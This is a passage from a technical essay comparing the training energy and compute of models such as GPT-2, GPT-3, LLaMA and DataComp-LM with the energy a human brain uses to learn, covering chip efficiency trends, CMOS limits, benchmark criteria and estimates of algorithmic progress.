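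A different calculation gives a less favourable result of 71 MWh for training GPT-3. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), a blog post that relays figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the gain in 8-bit operations per watt at 47% from the H100's generation to the GB200's and 83% from the GB200's to Rubin. The 47% figure matches the published specifications, which lends some support to the 83% figure. Raising the GB200's delivered efficiency by 83% gives 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, from which the 71 MWh follows.

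The two results differ by a factor of 2.2, probably because of how much power the chips draw. If gu-log's figure refers to the chip alone, a Rubin chip must draw about 2,300 watts at its peak. NVIDIA's facility has only 2,500 watts per chip, which would leave 9% for servers, networking and cooling, although these normally need at least as much power as the chips. The chips in NVIDIA's design therefore probably draw less than their maximum, and may not all be able to run at peak speed at once. Until someone publishes measured power from a training run on Rubin, the range of 32 to 71 MWh is more reliable than either end. Its geometric mean is 47 MWh, or about 1.8 × 10¹² FLOP per joule.

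Much of Rubin's advantage depends on short number formats. It is 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 in 8-bit arithmetic but only about 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit. If it does draw 2,300 watts, it performs slightly less 16-bit work per watt than the GB200.

NVIDIA's stated peak speed for training with 4-bit numbers is double its 8-bit figure. Tom's Hardware reports that this is 3.5 times the speed of the previous generation. If moving from 8 to 4 bits brought the same 1.5-fold net gain as moving from 16 to 8 did on the H100, GPT-3's computation would take about 32 MWh at the midpoint. However, using so few bits makes rounding errors more serious, and the format can't shrink much further.

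### The yearly trend

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (October 2024) reported that the efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled every two years. The most efficient chips for 16-bit work at that time were Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, and the H100, at 1.4 × 10¹². Epoch AI's overview *AI energy use*, which includes work up to September 2026, still gives a rate of roughly 40% a year.

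NVIDIA's recent chips are broadly consistent with this. The gains of 47% and 83% combine to a factor of 2.7. Large deployments of the H100 began in 2023 and Rubin followed in 2026, so the gain was 35% to 40% a year, though this is for 8-bit arithmetic. Whole AI supercomputers improved by about 34% a year up to 2025, almost entirely because of better chips.

Efficiency improves more slowly if the number format stays the same. In an earlier analysis of 32-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI found that the efficiency of chips used for machine learning doubled every 3.0 years, or 26% a year. New formats and circuits specialised for multiplying matrices produced further gains. Developers have already moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and 8-bit, and 4-bit is the only obvious step left, so the long-run rate could fall from 40% towards 26%. A tenfold gain takes about seven years at the higher rate and ten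 at the lower.

Comparing GPT-3's original run with Rubin suggests a much faster trend. Energy use falls 27-fold in six years, from 1,287 MWh in 2020 to 47 MWh in 2026, which is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 73% a year. But OpenAI used the V100, a chip from 2017, and achieved only 20% of its peak speed. Utilisation has since doubled to 40%, and that gain cannot be repeated. Without it, efficiency improved about 13.6-fold over the nine years between the V100 and Rubin, or 34% a year. A forecast should therefore start from the efficiency of current hardware and use a rate near 40%, because extrapolating from GPT-3's run would project one-off gains into the future.

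### How much computation 3.5 MWh buys

Turning the formula around gives the amount of training that human learning energy could power. Multiplying 3.5 MWh, or 1.26 × 10¹⁰ joules, by the delivered efficiency of each chip gives the last column of this table:

| Hardware and number format | Delivered FLOP per joule | Energy for GPT-3's computation | FLOP from 3.5 MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16-bit (original run) | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 1,287 MWh | 8.5 × 10²⁰ |
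| H100, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹¹ | 302 MWh | 3.6 × 10²¹ |
| H100, 8-bit | 4.3 × 10¹¹ | 205 MWh | 5.4 × 10²¹ |
| GB200, 8-bit | 6.7 × 10¹¹ | 129 MWh | 8.5 × 10²¹ |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 1.2–2.8 × 10¹² | 32–71 MWh | 1.6–3.5 × 10²² |

The H100 rows rest on tests of an actual GPT-3-sized model, while the last two rows borrow the H100's utilisation.

At the midpoint for Rubin, 3.5 MWh powers 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens. On GPT-3's original hardware, the same energy would have trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 140 billion tokens.

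Better hardware alone has reduced the energy gap between GPT-3's training and human learning from about 370-fold to between 9- and 20-fold. Software progress must close the remaining gap for the two to match on 2026 chips. If human learning is measured by the whole-body figure of 17.5 MWh, the remaining gap at the midpoint is less than threefold.

### How much further chips can improve

Almost all computer chips use CMOS, a technology in which switches called transistors represent zeros and ones by holding or releasing electric charge. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how efficient these chips could become. They added up the minimum energy needed to switch the transistors and to charge the wires between them, the two processes that use most of the power.

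For transistors, they multiplied the energy of one switch by the number of switches in a 4-bit operation. A simple 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and typically only a tenth of them switch at a time, so the minimum is about 30 switches. Control circuits can raise this to as many as 3,000. Real chips have far more circuitry. The H100, for example, has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle.

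The energy used by wires depends on their number, length and capacitance (the charge they hold per volt), and on the square of the voltage. Shorter wires and lower voltages save energy. But transistors become unreliable when the voltage is too low, so the estimate uses a minimum of 0.1 volts, compared with about 0.7 today.

Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a plausible range and drew thousands of random combinations. Their central estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. This lowers the limit to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's peak. The standard deviation is a factor of five, so the remaining improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. At 40% a year, a 200-fold gain would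 take about 16 years from the H100.

The central estimate requires transistors to shrink well beyond current industry plans. A 2022 industry roadmap projected that the spacing between transistor gates would fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, and that the voltage would reach 0.6 volts. Putting those values into the formula for wires, with today's capacitance and 300 wires per operation, gives a limit of about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ 4-bit operations per joule. NVIDIA's facility figure for Rubin is 1.4 × 10¹³, which leaves room for a 17-fold improvement. That is close to the 9- to 20-fold gap between GPT-3's computation and human learning energy, so if miniaturisation slows as projected, chips alone might only just close the gap.

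These practical limits are far above the thermodynamic minimum. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. At the central CMOS limit, a single 4-bit operation would still use about 74,000 times that much energy. Some of the difference comes from reliability, since a transistor that held a bit with the minimum energy would often flip by accident. Most of the rest comes from charging wires and from the many switches in each operation.

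The Landauer bound applies only to computations that erase information. Reversible computing, which recovers the energy stored in a circuit instead of releasing it as heat, could in principle go below it. Ho and colleagues excluded reversible designs, analogue chips, optical connections and chips that compute inside their memory, because they would all require a major change in how manufacturers build processors.

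Conventional chips may still match the brain's energy efficiency. At 40% utilisation and an overhead of 2.44, chips at the central 16-bit limit would perform about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. This is almost exactly the efficiency implied by Carlsmith's central but very uncertain estimate of the brain's computation.

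## Training energy of models that match GPT-2 and GPT-3

Published training runs show how far improvements in software and hardware have together lowered the energy needed to train models that match GPT-2 and GPT-3. The size of the reduction depends on how we define a match.

### Choosing a test

Prediction error on a fixed set of text is the most precise measure of a model's level, because it falls smoothly during training. Trendshift's *AI prompts* reproduces the description of a public contest to train a language model until its average error on a collection of web text reaches 3.28. Contestants have cut the training time on eight H100 chips from 45 minutes to 3.

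However, errors on different texts can't be compared, because some text is easier to predict. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, maintains nanochat, a small open-source program for training language models. When he switched it to a new dataset in March 2026, the error fell from 0.746 to 0.719 bits per byte. He notes in nanochat's *Leaderboard* that the new figure can't be compared with the earlier ones. A fixed error level is therefore a good target for a contest with fixed data, but a poor basis for comparing models that different companies trained on different text.

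Benchmarks come closer to measuring ability. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in the humanities, sciences and other subjects, on which random guessing scores about 25%. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists GPT-3's score as 43.9% when the prompt includes five worked examples. Every model has to be given the same number of examples, because the number can change the score. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-3's score rises from 14.6% with no examples to 29.9% with 64.

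A model that is weaker overall can still pass a single benchmark if its training text resembles the test. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters that scored 29.0% on MMLU. When its developers trained the same design with the same number of FLOP but added instructions (example tasks with their answers) to the training text, it scored 43.9%, which equals GPT-3's score. The model may have learned some facts from the new text, but a rise of 15 points with no extra computation probably came largely from practice at answering questions.

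Fine-tuning a finished model on instructions has a similar effect. Touvron and colleagues list MMLU scores of 26.1% for OPT-30B, a model from Meta, 43.2% for a fine-tuned version of the same size, and 55.1% for Flan-T5-XXL, a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters. Flan-T5-XXL belongs to the same family as Google's T5, which took 85.7 MWh to train in 2019. If the two models needed similar amounts of pretraining, Google could have beaten GPT-3's score using under 100 MWh, with chips and methods that mostly predate GPT-3.

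A model can also pass because test questions appeared in its training data, which is called *contamination*. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *DataComp-LM*, a project that trained hundreds of models on different selections of web text. They deleted passages that matched questions and answers from MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, and retrained a model. Its scores rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7% on MMLU and from 77.9% to 78.4% on HellaSwag, so copied questions probably didn't account for the original results.

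Using more computation to answer each question can also raise a model's score. Touvron and colleagues had their models answer each question in a set of school mathematics problems 100 times and took the most common answer. This raised LLaMA-7B's score from 11.0% to 18.1%, just above the 17.8% that the larger LLaMA-13B scored with one answer per question. The smaller model takes less energy to train, but generating 100 answers to each question takes far more energy than generating one.

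Combining many benchmarks makes these problems less serious. Li and colleagues' CORE score averages 22 tests after rescaling each one:

rescaled score = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

A model that guesses gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1. GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU, for example, would become 0.25.

An average can still hide large differences. Falcon-7B and one of Li and colleagues' models both have a CORE score of 0.441, but they score 27.4% and 38.3% on MMLU. A large gain on one test can also lift the whole average, as Touvron and colleagues' results show:

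| Test | GPT-3 | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 43.9 | 35.1 | 46.9 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 60.5 | 76.5 | 78.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.0 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 76.1 | 79.2 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 70.2 | 70.1 | 73.0 |
| ARC, easy (school science) | 68.8 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| ARC, challenge | 51.4 | 47.6 | 52.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 57.6 | 57.2 | 56.4 |
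| **Average without MMLU** | **66.9** | **68.6** | **70.6** |

LLaMA-7B has a higher average score than GPT-3 on the seven common-sense tests, but a lower score on five of them. Its higher average comes mostly from one test, BoolQ, without which GPT-3 has the slightly higher average.

A model therefore reaches the GPT-3 level if it scores at least 43.9% on MMLU with five examples and matches or beats GPT-3 on most of the seven common-sense tests. It must give one answer per question, and its developers must not have fine-tuned it on instructions after pretraining. LLaMA-13B qualifies because it scores higher than GPT-3 on MMLU and on five of the seven common-sense tests, but LLaMA-7B doesn't qualify. The fine-tuning condition doesn't exclude models with instructions mixed into their pretraining text, such as Gamayun, which is one reason to require the common-sense tests as well as MMLU.

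### Matching GPT-2 in three hours

Karpathy's nanochat provides the best-documented reproduction of an older model's abilities. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, has about 1.5 billion parameters and a CORE score of 0.2565. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy reports exceeding that score in January 2026 after 3.04 hours of training on a single server with eight H100s. Renting the server costs about $24 an hour, so the run cost $73. He puts the cost of the original run at $43,000, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

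The eight chips used 17 kWh at their rated 700 watts each. The rest of the server adds 53% if Epoch AI's figure for the newer GB200 also holds for the H100, and cooling and electrical losses add about 15% on average. That brings the total to 30 kWh. A 20-watt brain uses 17 kWh in five weeks and 30 kWh in two months.

The run took 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so each chip worked at half its peak speed. The run delivered about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, more than the 2.9 × 10¹¹ that Patel and Nishball's tests imply for 16-bit training, mainly because a single server needs no network linking it to others and the estimate assumes less overhead.

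Nanochat was much slower only a few months earlier. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reported in October that passing GPT-2 took about 12 hours on the same kind of server. Since then, every improvement has come from software:

| Date | Main change | Hours | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | First version | 12 | 118 kWh |
| 29 January 2026 | Many changes to design and training | 3.04 | 30 kWh |
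| 2 February 2026 | 8-bit numbers | 2.91 | 29 kWh |
| 5 February 2026 | More text processed per adjustment | 2.76 | 27 kWh |
| 3 March 2026 | New dataset, ClimbMix | 2.02 | 20 kWh |
| 9 March 2026 | Changes found by an AI agent | 1.80 | 18 kWh |

The energy column assumes that the server drew the same power throughout. Karpathy had tried several other datasets before ClimbMix, and each had made the results worse. The agent behind the last step worked unsupervised on a smaller model, and its changes carried over to the full-size one. *Nanochat*, programmerraja's guide to the code, gives a later record of 1.65 hours, which would take about 16 kWh.

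Patel and Nishball's speed tests did not show whether less precise numbers make training less effective. Karpathy found that 8-bit arithmetic made each adjustment slightly less useful but faster. The net gain was only 4%, far below the 1.5-fold speedup in the tests of a GPT-3-sized model. Model size may explain part of the difference, because the large multiplications that 8-bit arithmetic speeds up take a smaller share of training time in small models.

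These runs score so close to GPT-2 that some pass or fail by chance. Karpathy repeated the 3 March run seven times with identical settings. The seven CORE scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268 and averaged 0.257, just above GPT-2's score, but three fell below it. The five repetitions on 9 March averaged 0.269, so that result is less likely to be due to chance.

An earlier result on the same benchmark also suggests that training energy fell rapidly. In 2024, Li and colleagues used 240 H100-hours to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model that scored 0.311, well above GPT-2. On a server like Karpathy's, that would use about 290 kWh. His January run used a tenth as much, but it scored lower, and a fair comparison would adjust for that.

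### The original GPT-2 run

Karpathy calculates the original cost of training GPT-2 from 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. His sources are a 2019 Reddit discussion and a page describing the model, not a figure from OpenAI.

"TPU v3" can mean a single chip or the four-chip board that Google rented out as one unit, and the energy estimate changes fourfold depending on which is meant. In a 2019 *Ask HN* post, sharemywin asked what it would cost to copy GPT-2. One reply quoted a claim that OpenAI had used 256 TPU v3s, along with a correction to 32. The two numbers are consistent if the 256 were processor cores, since each board has eight. Weights &amp; Biases' *Pretraining a 124 M Parameter GPT 2 Language Model* also describes a single TPU v3 as having eight cores. The guide by programmerraja still gives the original hardware as 256 TPU v3s.

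Two independent replications of GPT-2 support the view that OpenAI used the larger machine, with four-chip boards rather than single chips. *Addendum* describes training one of them for about a week on 512 TPU v3 cores and calls that system more powerful than OpenAI's. That is twice as many cores as OpenAI would have had with four-chip boards and eight times as many as with single chips. *OpenGPT-2* puts the cloud computing cost of the other replication at about $50,000, close to Karpathy's figure of $43,000.

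OpenAI therefore probably used 128 chips. Patterson and colleagues found that a TPU v3 used an average of 283 watts. At that power, with 10% more for cooling and electrical losses, the 168-hour run would have used 6.7 MWh. With only 32 chips, it would have used 1.7 MWh.

Matching GPT-2 took about 220 times less energy in January 2026 than in 2019, which means the energy needed fell by a factor of 2.2 a year. By March it took about 380 times less. If OpenAI's TPUs were as efficient as those that trained T5, the original GPT-2 run used about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 70 times as many as nanochat's January run. Better hardware and higher utilisation would then account for only about a threefold saving.

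Cost fell further than energy because renting computing power became cheaper. A four-chip TPU board drew about 1.25 kilowatts with overhead and cost $8 an hour. An H100 in Karpathy's server draws about 1.23 kilowatts and costs $3 an hour. The rental price per kilowatt-hour used therefore fell from about $6.40 to $2.40. Multiplying the 220-fold fall in energy by this 2.6-fold fall in price gives the 600-fold fall in cost. Cloud prices include the cost of chips and the provider's profit, so a fall in rental cost doesn't directly measure a fall in energy.

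Training GPT-2 originally took only about twice the 3.5 MWh that a human brain uses by age 20. If the energy needed to match GPT-2 then fell at a steady 2.2-fold a year, it dropped below the human figure within about a year. The 30 kWh needed in January 2026 is less than a hundredth of the human figure. However, GPT-2 has very limited abilities, and many of its answers are wrong or incoherent.

### Training runs compared with GPT-3

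GPT-3 has no equivalent of nanochat's contest, so the evidence comes from models that developers trained for other purposes. Published estimates of their training energy also differ in what they count. *BLOOM* (2022) gives 324 MWh for OPT-175B, Meta's model of GPT-3's size, and 433 MWh for the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM. Touvron and colleagues give 356 and 475 MWh for the same two models. Both pairs of figures are based on every A100 chip drawing its rated 400 watts throughout training, but Touvron and colleagues add 10% for cooling and electrical losses. Neither pair includes the energy used by the rest of the server.

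*OLMo* (2024) lists power and cooling separately for several models, which makes the figures easier to adjust. Energy use also depended on the chip, with OLMo-7B taking 104 MWh to train on NVIDIA A100s and 135 MWh on AMD MI250Xs, before cooling.

The table below uses the same overhead factor of 2.0 for A100s and H100s, based on Epoch AI's factors for servers and networks and on average cooling losses. The figures for GPT-3 and Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, instead use the energy or power reported for those runs. An asterisk marks models that benefited, or probably benefited, from the output of stronger models.

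| Model | Year | FLOP | Chip-hours | Energy, chips only | Energy, with overhead | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3.6 million V100 | – | 1,287 MWh | 43.9 | 78.9 |
| Gopher | 2021 | – | – | – | 1,150 MWh | 60.0 | 79.2 |
| OPT-175B | 2022 | – | 809,000 A100 | 324 MWh | 650 MWh | – | – |
| BLOOM | 2022 | – | 1.08 million A100 | 433 MWh | 870 MWh | – | – |
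| LLaMA-7B | 2023 | 4.0 × 10²² | 82,000 A100 | 33 MWh | 66 MWh | 35.1 | 76.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 2023 | 7.8 × 10²² | 135,000 A100 | 54 MWh | 108 MWh | 46.9 | 79.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 8.4 × 10²² | 185,000 A100 | 74 MWh | 148 MWh | 45.8 | – |
| DataComp-LM 7B, short run* | 2024 | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 3,700 H100 | 2.6 MWh | 5.2 MWh | 38.3 | – |
| DataComp-LM 7B, long run* | 2024 | 1.1 × 10²² | 7,300 H100 | 5.1 MWh | 10 MWh | 50.8 | 77.9 |
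| Gamayun 1.5B* | 2025 | 2.7 × 10²² | – | – | 19 MWh | 43.9 | – |

OPT and BLOOM were built to match GPT-3's size, but they don't necessarily match its abilities. Training them took less energy than training GPT-3, mainly because the chips were newer. Gopher clearly beats GPT-3 on MMLU, but training it took nearly as much energy.

The first large energy saving by a model with a well-documented match to GPT-3 came from LLaMA-13B in February 2023. It had one-thirteenth as many parameters as GPT-3 and was trained on more than three times as much text, which took a quarter of the FLOP. Touvron and colleagues published a figure of 59 MWh, which implies a 22-fold saving over GPT-3, but adding the energy used by the rest of the server reduces this to about 12-fold. The true saving may lie between the two, because chips often draw less than their rated power.

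Sixteen months later, Li and colleagues beat GPT-3's MMLU score with about a tenth of the energy used to train LLaMA-13B. They mostly changed the training data and left the model much the same. They started from a huge crawl of the web, removed duplicates and kept the top 10% of documents as scored by a classifier, a small program trained to favor certain kinds of text. It favored documents resembling either popular explanations from a Reddit forum or entries in OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by stronger models. The output of those models therefore influenced which documents were kept, but they didn't write the training text.

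The choice of data had a large effect. Li and colleagues' model scored 50.8% on MMLU, while a model trained on another filtered collection, FineWeb-Edu, scored 37.3%. Both had 7 billion parameters and were trained on 280 billion tokens. Li and colleagues' preference for text that resembles instructions may have helped their model on exam questions, but the gain extended beyond them. Their model also had a higher CORE score, 0.489 compared with 0.419, and nearly matched the 0.492 of Llama 2 7B, which was trained with seven times as many FLOP.

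Microsoft's Phi models rely much more heavily on text from stronger models. Li and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Phi-3 scores 69.9% on MMLU, the second-highest score among the similarly sized models they compare. They give no token count for it, so its training energy can't be calculated in the same way.

Gamayun's energy is estimated from its FLOP, assuming that the developers used H100s at 54% of their peak speed for 16-bit numbers. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) supports that assumption by reporting a complete training run of about five days in which 128 H100s averaged 56% of their peak. According to Gamayun's paper, its compute figures exclude the computation used to generate training data, which can be substantial.

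### Why newer small models don't show the minimum

Many small models from 2025 and 2026 used more computation than GPT-3. *ÜberWeb* (2026) estimates 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP for Qwen3-1.7B, which has a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters but was trained on 120 times as many tokens. Qwen3-8B took 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than five times as many as GPT-3. Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B took 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, fewer than GPT-3.

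These developers aren't trying to reach GPT-3's scores with the least training energy. Touvron and colleagues explain that the cheapest model to train to a given level is often not the cheapest to use. Training a smaller model for longer takes more energy, but the model then uses less for each answer, which saves money if many people use it. The researchers found that a 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens, more than seven times the roughly 140 billion that would be near-optimal for a model of that size.

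Small models' scores also show that more computation doesn't guarantee a match. Llama 3.2 1B took 6.7 × 10²² FLOP to train, six times as many as Li and colleagues' long run, but scored only 31.2% on MMLU before instruction tuning. OLMo 2 1B scored 42.6% after 3.6 × 10²² FLOP. Very small models may need much more text than somewhat larger ones to store the same amount of knowledge.

For these reasons, the runs with the lowest energy in the table are still from 2024. This doesn't mean software progress stopped then. A public contest rewards people for matching GPT-2 with less and less training, but developers have had little reason to try to match GPT-3 this way.

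### An estimate of 170 times fewer FLOP

A bottom-up estimate from around the start of 2024 suggested that OpenAI could match GPT-3 with 170 times fewer FLOP than the original run. The calculation multiplied plausible ranges for five improvements:

- a better basic design and training method, which cuts the FLOP by 1.25 to 6 times;
- *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, with a mean saving of 2.5 times;
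- unpublished methods at OpenAI, which save 1.5 to 13 times;
- a better balance between model size and amount of text, which saves about 3 times;
- better training data, which saves 1 to 6 times.

The 170-fold figure is the median of many random draws from these ranges and equals a 3.6-fold fall each year. The estimate excludes training text written by GPT-4.

Li and colleagues' long run used about 28 times fewer FLOP than GPT-3, a reduction six times smaller than the estimate. But their model used neither mixture of experts nor OpenAI's unpublished methods, which the estimate includes. Multiplying the middle values for the other three improvements gives about 20, so the part of the estimate that can be tested publicly looks reasonable and may even be too low. The rest depends heavily on how much OpenAI had discovered in private, which no published run can confirm.

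If the 170-fold figure was right, matching GPT-3 needed about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. On H100s with 16-bit numbers, that would take 1.8 MWh, half the energy a brain uses by age 20. OpenAI could then have trained a GPT-3-level model in 2024 with less energy than a brain uses in those 20 years.

### Whether the GPT-3 level has crossed

None of these training runs reached GPT-3's level with only 3.5 MWh. The closest is Li and colleagues' long run, at about 10 MWh, or 13.5 MWh using Patel and Nishball's higher estimate of 1,850 watts for each H100. The chips alone used 5.1 MWh at their rated power, so the run exceeds 3.5 MWh even without overhead.

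That run also scored higher than it needed to on MMLU. Li and colleagues' short run scored 38.3%, and the long one, with twice as much text, scored 50.8%. If each 1% increase in text added the same amount to the score, the model would have reached 43.9% after about 190 billion tokens. That would have taken 7 to 9 MWh, still at least twice the brain's total.

If we count the whole body's 17.5 MWh instead, Li and colleagues' long run matched GPT-3 on MMLU with less energy than a human lifetime in June 2024. It also came within a percentage point of GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but its results on the other common-sense tests don't establish a full match by the definition above. LLaMA-13B used the least energy of the models in the table that clearly meet the definition. Its 108 MWh is 31 times the brain's total and 6 times the body's.

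| Test of a match | Lowest training energy | Below 3.5 MWh (brain)? | Below 17.5 MWh (body)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's CORE score | 0.02 MWh | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-3's MMLU score | 10 MWh | No | Yes |
| GPT-3's MMLU score and most common-sense tests | 108 MWh | No | No |

The energy needed to match GPT-3 on MMLU fell about 126-fold over the four years from GPT-3 to Li and colleagues' long run, or 3.4-fold a year. The FLOP needed fell 2.3-fold a year, and the FLOP delivered per joule rose nearly 1.5-fold a year. Under the more demanding definition of a match, energy fell 12-fold from GPT-3 to LLaMA-13B, or about 2.5-fold a year.

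Both rates start from an inefficient training run. GPT-3's computation would have taken about 660 MWh on Google's chips of the time, and using that figure as the starting point lowers the MMLU rate to 2.8-fold a year. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while Li and colleagues consider about 20 near-optimal. Correcting that imbalance saved a lot of computation, but developers can make that correction only once.

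Newer chips alone could have brought the training energy for the MMLU result below the brain's energy use. If we divide the earlier estimates for GPT-3's computation by 28, repeating Li and colleagues' long run with 8-bit numbers would take about 4.6 MWh on GB200s and 1.1 to 2.5 MWh on Rubin chips. Those figures assume that 8-bit training is as effective as 16-bit and speeds up a small model as much as a large one. Karpathy's 4% gain suggests that the real saving could be considerably smaller.

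## How fast better software reduces the compute needed

By 2024, developers could match GPT-3's MMLU score with about 28 times fewer FLOP than OpenAI used in 2020, a fall of 2.3-fold a year. That rate is based on one test and a handful of models, and larger studies disagree widely. Anson Ho collected the published estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, and their error bars ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The rate is hard to measure because developers often keep their training compute secret, and most tests become too easy before researchers can use them to compare models many years apart.

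### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

One way to estimate the rate is to choose a capability level, list the models that have reached it, and keep only those trained with fewer FLOP than every earlier one. The slope of a straight line fitted to these models, with FLOP on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly fall.

For GPT-3's MMLU score, three of the training runs described earlier set a record:

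| Model | Date | FLOP | Fall since previous record | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | – | – |
| LLaMA-13B | February 2023 | 7.8 × 10²² | 4.0-fold | 1.7-fold |
| DataComp-LM 7B, long run | June 2024 | 1.1 × 10²² | 7.1-fold | 4.3-fold |

Llama 2 7B and Gamayun also reached the score, but each took more FLOP than an earlier model, so the fit excludes them. The best-fitting line through the three remaining models shows the FLOP needed falling 2.2-fold a year. Starting the line at LLaMA-13B would give 4.3-fold, about twice the rate, even though the evidence about recent models is the same. Ho notes that fits to so few points sometimes produce absurd results, including one of 30,000-fold a year.

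### Fitting an equation to many models

The alternative is to use every model with a known date, size and score, whether or not it set a record. Researchers assume an equation that links loss to compute and time, then find the values that fit the data best. Three invented models show how this works:

| Model | Year | FLOP | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2020 | 10²¹ | 3.00 |
| B | 2020 | 10²² | 2.80 |
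| C | 2022 | 10²² | 2.60 |

A and B date from the same year, so the 0.20 difference in their losses must come from B's tenfold larger compute. B and C used the same compute, so the 0.20 difference between them must come from two years of better software, or 0.10 a year. One year of software progress therefore lowers the loss half as much as a tenfold increase in compute. On a logarithmic scale, half of a tenfold increase is a factor of √10, or about 3.2, so better software divides the compute needed to reach a given loss by about 3.2 each year.

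The same equation implies that a developer in 2022 could have reached B's loss with 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of what B took, although nobody trained such a model. Researchers can therefore use models that all reached different levels to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed level falls, but the estimate will be wrong if the assumed equation is wrong.

### Estimates for 2012 to 2023

In an early measurement in 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI looked for the models that could match AlexNet's accuracy with the least training compute. AlexNet was the leading image-recognition network of 2012, and its accuracy was measured on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Working mostly with public re-implementations of later networks, they found that by 2019 the same accuracy took 44 times less compute. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold reduction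 each year. Over the same period, the historical trend in hardware prices would have cut costs 11-fold.

Other tasks showed faster gains over shorter periods. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, used 61 times less compute to beat an English-to-French translation system from three years earlier, a gain of 3.9-fold a year. OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota 2 with five times less compute three months after the original. That rate would amount to 625-fold over a full year, but the first version of a system often contains waste that its developers can remove only once. Hernandez and Brown warned that they had few data points and didn't know whether the trends would apply to other tasks.

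For language models, the standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They fitted an equation to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, whose losses researchers had measured on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, another standard collection of text. In simplified notation, the equation is:

loss = (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−at) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−bt)

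Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the time in years. The first term is the error from having too few parameters, and the second is the error from having too little text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these errors shrink as the model and its dataset grow, while a and b determine how quickly they shrink over time as methods improve.

In this equation, a year of progress has the same effect as multiplying the parameters by e^(a/α) and the tokens by e^(b/β). Training FLOP are proportional to parameters times tokens, so these two factors multiply. If better methods had the same effect as doubling the parameters every 20 months and the tokens every 14.5 months, they would have the same effect as doubling compute every 8.4 months.

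Ho and colleagues' central estimate is also that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold reduction a year. Their 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year. They compared around 90 versions of the equation by testing how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. The estimate covers only pretraining, not later stages such as fine-tuning.

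### When better software and larger budgets go together

The three-model example assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good software. But some have better methods than others, and the quality of a developer's methods may affect how much compute it chooses to use. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that this form of selection bias could make the estimated rate much too high or too low.

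The method overestimates software progress when the developers that use the most compute have the worst software, and underestimates it when they have the best. If B's developer in the example had poor methods, so that B reached a higher loss of 2.90, a tenfold increase in compute would seem to lower the loss by 0.10, half its true effect, and two years of software progress would seem to lower it by 0.30. The estimated rate of progress would then rise from 3.2-fold to 32-fold a year. If B's developer instead had unusually good methods and B reached 2.70, the estimate would fall to 1.5-fold a year.

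According to Epoch AI, Whitfill's argument implies that the true growth rate could be as low as one ninth of the published one, and Ho calls the objection potentially devastating. At that rate, the compute needed would halve every 76 months, a 1.1-fold efficiency gain each year.

A rate this slow is hard to reconcile with the models that matched GPT-3. At 1.1-fold a year, four years of progress would save about a third of the FLOP, but Li and colleagues beat GPT-3's MMLU score with 96% fewer. Part of that saving came from correcting GPT-3's shortage of training text. Whitfill's objection doesn't apply to this comparison, though, because the comparison doesn't assume anything about how compute affects loss.

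### Catch-up from 2023 to 2025

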